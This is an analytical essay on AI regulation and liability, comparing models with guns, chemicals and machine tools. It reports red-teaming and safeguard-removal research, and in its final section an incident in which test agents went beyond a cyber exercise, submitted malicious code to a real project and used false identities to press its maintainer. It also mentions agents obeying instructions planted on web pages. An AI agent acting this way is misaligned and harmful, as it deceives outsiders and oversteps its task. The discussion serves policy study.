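In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. It held that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. That made the licensing rule a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts distrust more than almost any other limit on speech. The panel also objected that officials had nearly unlimited discretion and that applicants could not get a prompt ruling from a judge. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but they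 never did. The opinion is therefore not binding, although *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) describes its influence as pervasive.

The ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) has legal force. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. The government could still restrict code because of what it does, if the restriction served an important purpose and burdened speech no more than necessary, so Junger could still lose. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied a similar test to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, and upheld the ban on distributing it.

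In the gun case, the Third Circuit rejected the comparison between code and music. It reasoned that playing a score is always expression, while code can do a job without expressing anything. It borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery but still isn't speech. At least in that court, anyone who claims protection for code must now show what the code communicates and to whom.

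In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Defense Distributed argues that a court should instead accept that the files are speech before considering what they can do. It describes the files as "mere information stores" because they make nothing without a printer, other software and a person to run them.

### Are model weights speech?

That description fits model weights fairly well, because they are a list of numbers that does nothing until someone loads it into other software. Rozenshtein still thinks weights fall comfortably outside the First Amendment. Someone who knows a little Python can read a toy model's source code, but even an expert can't read its weights, which serve almost entirely to make a machine act. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes weights, since an automated training process produces them.

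Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they model human expression. This argument seems too broad. A statistical model of how people write contains a lot of information about their writing, but a developer that posts it isn't telling anyone anything in particular.

A better argument for First Amendment protection is that researchers can use weights to communicate with other experts, as when a scientist publishes a small model so that colleagues can study why it gives dishonest answers. The court in the DVD case was willing to presume that even machine-readable code is speech when one programmer sends it to another. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, urged the Commerce Department to consider the First Amendment when regulating open models. The argument is much weaker for a large commercial model, because nearly everyone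 who downloads it does so to run it.

Users may have rights of their own. Rozenshtein accepts that a government could not ban a video game just because nobody can read its object code, and that the same might be true of a model. He answers that most people use hosted models and so don't need the weights. This argument holds only while some company is willing to sell them access to a comparable hosted model.

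Courts seem likely to allow some limits on publishing weights, but a licensing scheme like the one in Bernstein's case would be at risk. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, doubt that the First Amendment protects weights, but still classify a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, sensibly advises including First Amendment protections in any licensing law, because nobody knows whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, must go to court to keep a film off the screen, and must prove there that the ban is justified.

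### The ghost-gun decision

A published model may look harmless until somebody removes its safeguards. Gun law has dealt with a similar problem in kits for making "ghost guns", which have no serial numbers. Sellers sold the kits without background checks, arguing that a box of parts was not a gun. Police sent about 1,600 ghost guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

In 2022 the federal government issued a rule that brought many gun kits under ordinary gun law, and the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (March 2025). The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. Justice Neil Gorsuch discussed a kit called Buy Build Shoot, which a person who had never seen it before turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. He compared such kits to an IKEA table, which people call a table while it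 is still in the box. He also accepted that some kits might need too much work for the Act to cover them.

Congress could similarly define dangerous models by what someone can readily turn them into. Suppose a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but its safeguards make it refuse. If a few dollars of fine-tuning ends the refusals, the model is like the Buy Build Shoot kit, and officials should judge it as if it had no safeguards. If a model instead has no advanced chemistry knowledge, and a terrorist would need years of laboratory data to train it, it is closer to a block of steel, which the ghost-gun rule does not cover. A regulator could test for the difference by giving experts a fixed budget, say $10,000, to see what they can get the model to do.

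The word "readily" would be harder to apply to models than to guns. A gun kit that takes 21 minutes to finish this year will take about 21 minutes next year, but a change to a model that needs a research team today may be easy for a hobbyist by then, and the weights will still be available.

The decision is also no guide to regulating a model once the law covers it. Kit makers must now add serial numbers, and dealers must run background checks on buyers. Nobody can run those checks on the readers of a public website, so the only real choice is whether to allow publication. And the Court was interpreting a 1968 statute, while Congress has passed nothing like it for AI.

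### Who pays after a stranger modifies a model?

Suppose a company publishes a model that refuses to help with bombs. A stranger removes the refusals and posts the altered version under a false name, and someone else uses it to plan an attack. Since the attacker can't pay and nobody can find the stranger, the victims will want to sue the company.

American courts have decided many cases about altered machines. In 1980 New York's highest court ruled for the maker of a plastic-moulding machine after a factory cut a hole in its safety gate and a worker was injured, because the machine had been safe when it left the maker. But in 1998, in a case about a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. Courts in many other states ask whether the maker should have foreseen the change. AI developers can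 hardly deny that they foresee the removal of safeguards, since researchers have repeatedly shown how easy it is.

A warning would be useless here, because the person who removes a model's refusals wants the result. A fairer test is what the company knew, or should have found out, when it published the weights. The company was arguably negligent if it never tested the model with the refusals removed, or if it published despite alarming results, whatever that person did later. It has a good defence if the dangerous knowledge came from data that person added, much like the original developer in Ramakrishnan's example of the careless university.

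European rules place more responsibility on the person who modifies the model. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, whoever substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. The AI Act has a similar rule, but Gomes points out that minor changes don't count, and the most dangerous changes are often minor. The European Commission's guidelines suggest treating someone as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters with three passes over 100 examples of about 1,000 words each takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a ten-millionth of the threshold.

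Publishing also protects a developer from some claims. The case against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge depends on what its staff read. A developer that publishes its weights never sees users' conversations, so it can't report them or close an account. If courts are strict with developers that monitor users but don't address those that can't, liability law will join export law in giving companies a reason to publish.

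Strict liability would remove that reason, but it would probably end open publication by any company with money to lose. A developer earns little or nothing from a free download and could not limit what it might owe. The remaining publishers would be anonymous, poor or based in countries that ignore American judgments.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A control on closed models can delay the spread of a capability only until open-weight models catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (October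 2026) put the gap for cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures are averages over many tasks, so the gap for a particular dangerous ability could be longer or shorter.

How much a few months' delay helps depends on how fast defenders can work. Suppose a closed model becomes able, on 1 January, to find serious flaws in hospital software. If open-weight models are seven months behind, one will be able to do the same around 1 August. If the developer first limits access to vetted security teams, they could fix most of the flaws by April, before an open-weight model can find them. Seven months would help much less against a new pathogen if a vaccine takes two years. Once an open-weight model catches up, filters and identity checks on the closed model still stop careless criminals, but a determined one can download the open-weight model instead.

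The figures also suggest that a purely American ban on publishing weights would achieve little. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so foreign attackers would lose access only to weaker ones.

Governments can still limit the use of published weights a little through hardware. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2 trillion or more parameters would fill the memory of at least 25 H100 chips, so most people who want to run it at full size have to rent computers from a company that could check its customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints, and the supply of computing power is an obvious candidate. Restricting that supply would be less effective for smaller models, which people can run at home.

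### The case for openness

Advocates of open weights see the lack of a gatekeeper as the main benefit. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* calls open models "the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism". A dissident who uses a hosted model has to trust a company with her questions, and a government can pressure that company to hand over her records or close her account. If she runs the model on her own computer, no company holds her records or controls her access.

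People in poorer countries have a similar worry about dependence. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. Few of the other countries could train a large model, but their hospitals and universities can download a small one and adapt it to a local language. The June order strengthened the case for publishing weights, since a downloaded model would have kept working when Anthropic switched Fable off.

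Advocates also doubt that restrictions would make anyone safer. Gomes expects people who lose access to open models to move to unofficial copies and foreign providers, which have less oversight. An article in Just Security warns that export controls would force developers to vet every user, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about domestic misuse.

Companies on both sides of this debate have a business interest in it. In July 2026, when officials were considering limits on Chinese open models, Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, so it gains from openness. Masnick (2026) reports in *open weights* that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. He accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while wanting to ban whatever makes open models good. Anthropic sells access to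 closed models, so it has an interest too.

The argument from freedom is strong for the great majority of models, which can't do much harm even without safeguards. It is much weaker for a model that could help a small group kill thousands of people, because dissidents don't need that ability and the victims never agreed to the risk. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models is a terrible idea, but that developers should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not they plan to publish it. For an open-weight model, this requires testing with the safeguards removed. A developer that found something alarming could delay publication while defenders prepared, or remove the dangerous knowledge from the training data and retrain the model.

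## Which differences between weapons and general-purpose models matter?

General-purpose models differ from weapons in four ways that should affect the law. Most of their uses are harmless, which is a fair argument against banning them but not against controlling a few dangerous uses. Their danger is harder to measure, and they can become more capable after release, so officials should revisit the rules often. Models also sometimes do harm that no user wanted, which calls for stricter rules because the developer can't blame that harm on a user's crime.

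### Banning something useful

Manufacturers design guns to wound, but most gun owners never shoot anybody, just as most chatbot users never plan an attack. The important difference is how much harmless users would lose from a ban. Suppose a type of rifle and a chatbot each cause $50 million of harm a year. If the rifle has 100,000 owners who would each pay $50 a year to keep it, banning it costs them $5 million. If 50 million people would each pay $100 a year to keep the chatbot, banning it costs them $5 billion, 100 times the harm it prevents.

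Machine tools and chemicals also have many uses, and governments control them without banning them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A toxic chemical or its ingredients count as a weapon unless someone holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. An ink factory can therefore keep its thiodiglycol, but it must report using more than a tonne a year, and inspectors can visit the larger plants.

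A rule about quantity doesn't transfer well to models. An ink factory that orders 50 times as much thiodiglycol as its ink requires looks suspicious, but a poisoner might need only a few answers from a chatbot. A rule about purpose transfers better. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating how people use AI and what effects it has, and using technical measures such as computing power only sparingly. A bank regulator could then check a model that decides on loans, and an employment regulator could check one that screens job applicants.

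This is sensible for banks and employers, which have regulators and reputations to worry about. Someone who wants to poison a reservoir has neither and already intends to break the criminal law, so somebody else has to stop him. That is why export officials control jig grinders instead of waiting to see what buyers make with them. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by asking regulators to consider the whole chain of events leading to a harm. For a biological attack, that chain includes the companies that make DNA to order, which can screen their customers' requests.

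The developer of a hosted model can also, imperfectly, let it answer questions about pesticides and refuse questions about nerve agents, whereas nobody can build a grinder that finishes parts for airliners but not for missiles. Generality is therefore a weaker excuse for the developer than for the toolmaker, at least until the developer publishes the weights. Generality is still a good reason to keep the restrictions narrow, since a filter that blocks all of chemistry would do much of the same harm as a ban.

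### How developers measure danger

An inspector can measure a grinder's precision. American law defines a short-barrelled rifle as one with a barrel under 16 inches, which anyone can check with a ruler. Developers have no comparable measurement for a model's danger, so they set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards.

A developer first chooses a danger, such as biological weapons. It then defines a worrying level of help, perhaps enabling someone with basic training to make a known pathogen. It tests each new model with exam-style questions, attempts by experts and sometimes experiments with novices. If the model reaches that level, the developer adds safeguards, such as stronger filters or better protection for the weights.

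Developers set these thresholds themselves and can change them, whereas a rifle maker can't change the 16-inch barrel-length threshold to suit a new product. Singhal notes that Anthropic periodically revises its thresholds. Meta consults outside experts about possible catastrophes and promises to keep the risk "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable.

Outside testers would still have trouble evaluating a general-purpose model. Wang and colleagues explain that if a model has one task, testers can hold back some cases with known answers and count the model's mistakes. A general-purpose model has no set task, and its exam scores may be weak evidence of how much it helps a real person.

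Automated scoring can also mislead. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), Riegler, Schwall and colleagues made 225 attempts to get harmful help from each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Another AI model, acting as judge, scored 61% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude as successes. One of the researchers then read the supposed successes and found usable harmful content in 46% of all the attempts on GPT-4o and in none of those on Claude. The judge had often counted a well-organised refusal as help. One reader's opinion isn't conclusive, and two automated graders using a published scoring guide gave Claude success rates of 5% and 12%. But like the researcher, they found a much wider gap between the models than the first judge had.

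### The trial with 153 novices

A more direct method is to test whether people succeed more often with a model than without one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

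From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they tried to make was harmless. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The people who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

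The trial is only mildly reassuring about those models. So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.6 times.

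Even a 1.4-fold increase could matter if the harm is large enough. Suppose 20 people a year try to start a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The expected harm is $20 billion a year. If AI makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected harm rises by $8 billion a year.

The trial may also overstate the danger, because it supplied a working laboratory and let people attempt the steps separately, while a real attacker would have to find equipment and put everything together. But it could instead understate the danger, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

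### Why the results date quickly

A rifle test from 2025 is still accurate for that rifle, but tests of general-purpose models can soon be out of date because developers release new models so often. The novice trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was released partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The researchers published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Anyone who cites the trial in December 2026 as evidence about the newest models will be relying on tests of models more than a year old.

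The age of the models matters most for the DNA task, where they often gave participants wrong answers. Hong and colleagues warn that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors, and that the study's results shouldn't be used to estimate the worst case. Models have also improved quickly at computer security tasks. Riegler and colleagues report that in April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

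Regulators can't run an eight-week trial for every release, but they could give the models from the trial a quick written test and see how the scores relate to what the novices achieved in the laboratory. A new model's score on the same test would then roughly indicate how dangerous it is. The comparison would become less reliable as models improved, so somebody would have to repeat the laboratory work every year or so, which would still cost much less than misjudging the risk of a pandemic.

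Regulators also have to decide what to compare a model with. The novice trial used internet access without AI as its baseline. On the severity scale that Anthropic and its partners drafted in the summer, a bypass scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time without extra expert help. Anthropic similarly said that weaker models could match Fable 5's reported output.

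Regulators who compare each new model only with existing tools can miss a gradual increase in danger. If each of five successive releases multiplies an attack's chance of success by 1.2, no single release looks alarming, but together they make the attack about 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Regulators therefore also need a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI in 2025.

### Classifications that expire

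A model can become more dangerous even if nobody changes its weights. Developers and their customers run a model inside other software, often called a harness, which gives the model files and tools and checks its work. Riegler and colleagues cite research that tested one model with different harnesses on 89 computing tasks. Its score ranged from 20% to 80%. If a regulator had set a limit of 50%, the same model would have been above or below it depending on the harness.

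Their own experiment used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They planted nine flaws in a program and asked the model to find them. With components the researchers had built for the job, the system found all nine. Without them, the model found none by the stricter of two measures and two by the looser one. The exact numbers mean little because the experiment tested only one program, but it shows that a rule based on model size can miss a capable system by a wide margin. China's draft threshold of 2 trillion parameters is more than 1,600 times the size of this model.

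Guns also change after sale, though less than models do. The Las Vegas gunman used bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Federal officials had decided that many bump stocks weren't machine guns. They reversed that decision in 2018, but lost in the Supreme Court in 2024. Chicago's suit against Glock is partly about a small device that makes Glock pistols fire automatically.

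In the United States, a part designed solely to make a gun fully automatic counts as a machine gun, so gun law can control the part directly. This approach would work badly for AI because the harness around a model often consists of ordinary programming tools. For example, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns is as useful to a hospital's security team as to a thief.

Riegler and colleagues would instead make whoever builds and controls the complete system responsible for assessing it. They argue that the EU's AI Act has no clear category for that person. Their proposal suits a company that sells a security product built on someone else's model, but not a hobbyist who assembles a harness in an evening and doesn't intend to assess it. The model's developer should therefore test the model with the best tools available at release, and again as the tools improve.

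An official classification should also expire. Six months might be reasonable, with an earlier review if an update or a new public tool sharply improves the model's results. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had a more flexible power to evaluate general-purpose models already on the market and restrict their availability if necessary.

Developers can object that nobody will build a business on a model that might lose its approval twice a year. That risk is real, but other industries accept a similar one. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, two years after US regulators had approved it. Expiry dates should also help developers, because restrictions would end unless officials could still justify them. Expiry dates do little to control weights that have already been published, so officials would need to leave a larger margin for error before publication.

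### When no user wanted the harm

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act over many steps. Their task was to obtain protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

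Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, or about 21% of the 43 runs with that model, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is weak evidence about ordinary use because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

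The faulty instructions don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because agents also went too far in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI's researchers later recreated the test in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave poor reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results.

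Now suppose the maintainer had accepted the code, and a hospital that used the software had lost its patients' records. If the hospital sued Anthropic, the company couldn't blame a criminal. The only third party besides the model was AISI, a government laboratory whose staff were running a test and did not want the attack, and no court can convict a model. A shield like PLCAA or the White House's proposal would fit this case poorly because both depend on somebody else's unlawful conduct.

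The closest gun case to an AI agent is a pistol that fires when its owner drops it. PLCAA lets the owner sue the maker, and it would be strange to give the agent's developer more protection than that maker has.

The hospital could not rely on aiding and abetting, because there was no criminal for Anthropic to help. But *Operational Agency* argues that an agent's action need not break the chain of causation, because it may be the very danger that the developer's carelessness created. In California, *Civil Code section 1714.46* already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame another party's carelessness.

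Philosophers call the worry behind such laws the responsibility gap. If a machine acts in ways nobody could predict or control, it may seem unfair to hold anyone responsible. Civil law has long dealt with a similar problem by making people pay for damage done by their dogs, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out. The gap is more serious in criminal law, where a prosecutor usually has to prove what somebody knew or intended.

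Developers can reply that people are still involved, even if none of them is a criminal. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that AISI's incident and several others had a common failure: "they weren't being monitored". Anthropic could therefore argue that AISI should bear much of the hospital's loss because it removed the filters, opened the internet connection and didn't watch closely enough. That seems a fair argument for dividing the loss, but it isn't a good one for letting the developer pay nothing, because a model that deceives strangers to finish a test is itself flawed.

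Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests how a court might divide responsibility between an agent's user and its developer. In one of his examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would treat this as an unauthorised way of pursuing the man's goal and ask whether the software should have stopped for his approval. If an agent instead pursued a goal its user had never set, the user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. A user who knowingly gave an agent very wide powers could share the blame.

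On this test, the AISI attack looks more like the sponsorship than like the pursuit of a new goal, because the agent was still trying to complete its task. Both Anthropic and AISI might then have to pay. The distinction could be hard to apply in other cases, since almost any strange action can look like a means to some goal.

A criminal could also exploit the rule by ordering an attack and then claiming that the agent had acted alone. Sometimes the criminal responsible is a hidden third party. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes agents that obey instructions planted on a web page while working for an innocent user. The developer can then argue about whether it should have protected the agent from such instructions.

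To tell these cases apart, courts will need records of what the user asked and what the agent did. Yao proposes that if the records are missing, a court could assume the worst about whoever was supposed to keep them. If the developer hosts the agent, that would usually be the developer. If the user runs an open-weight model at home, it would more often be the user, who may have deleted the records and may have no money to pay the hospital.
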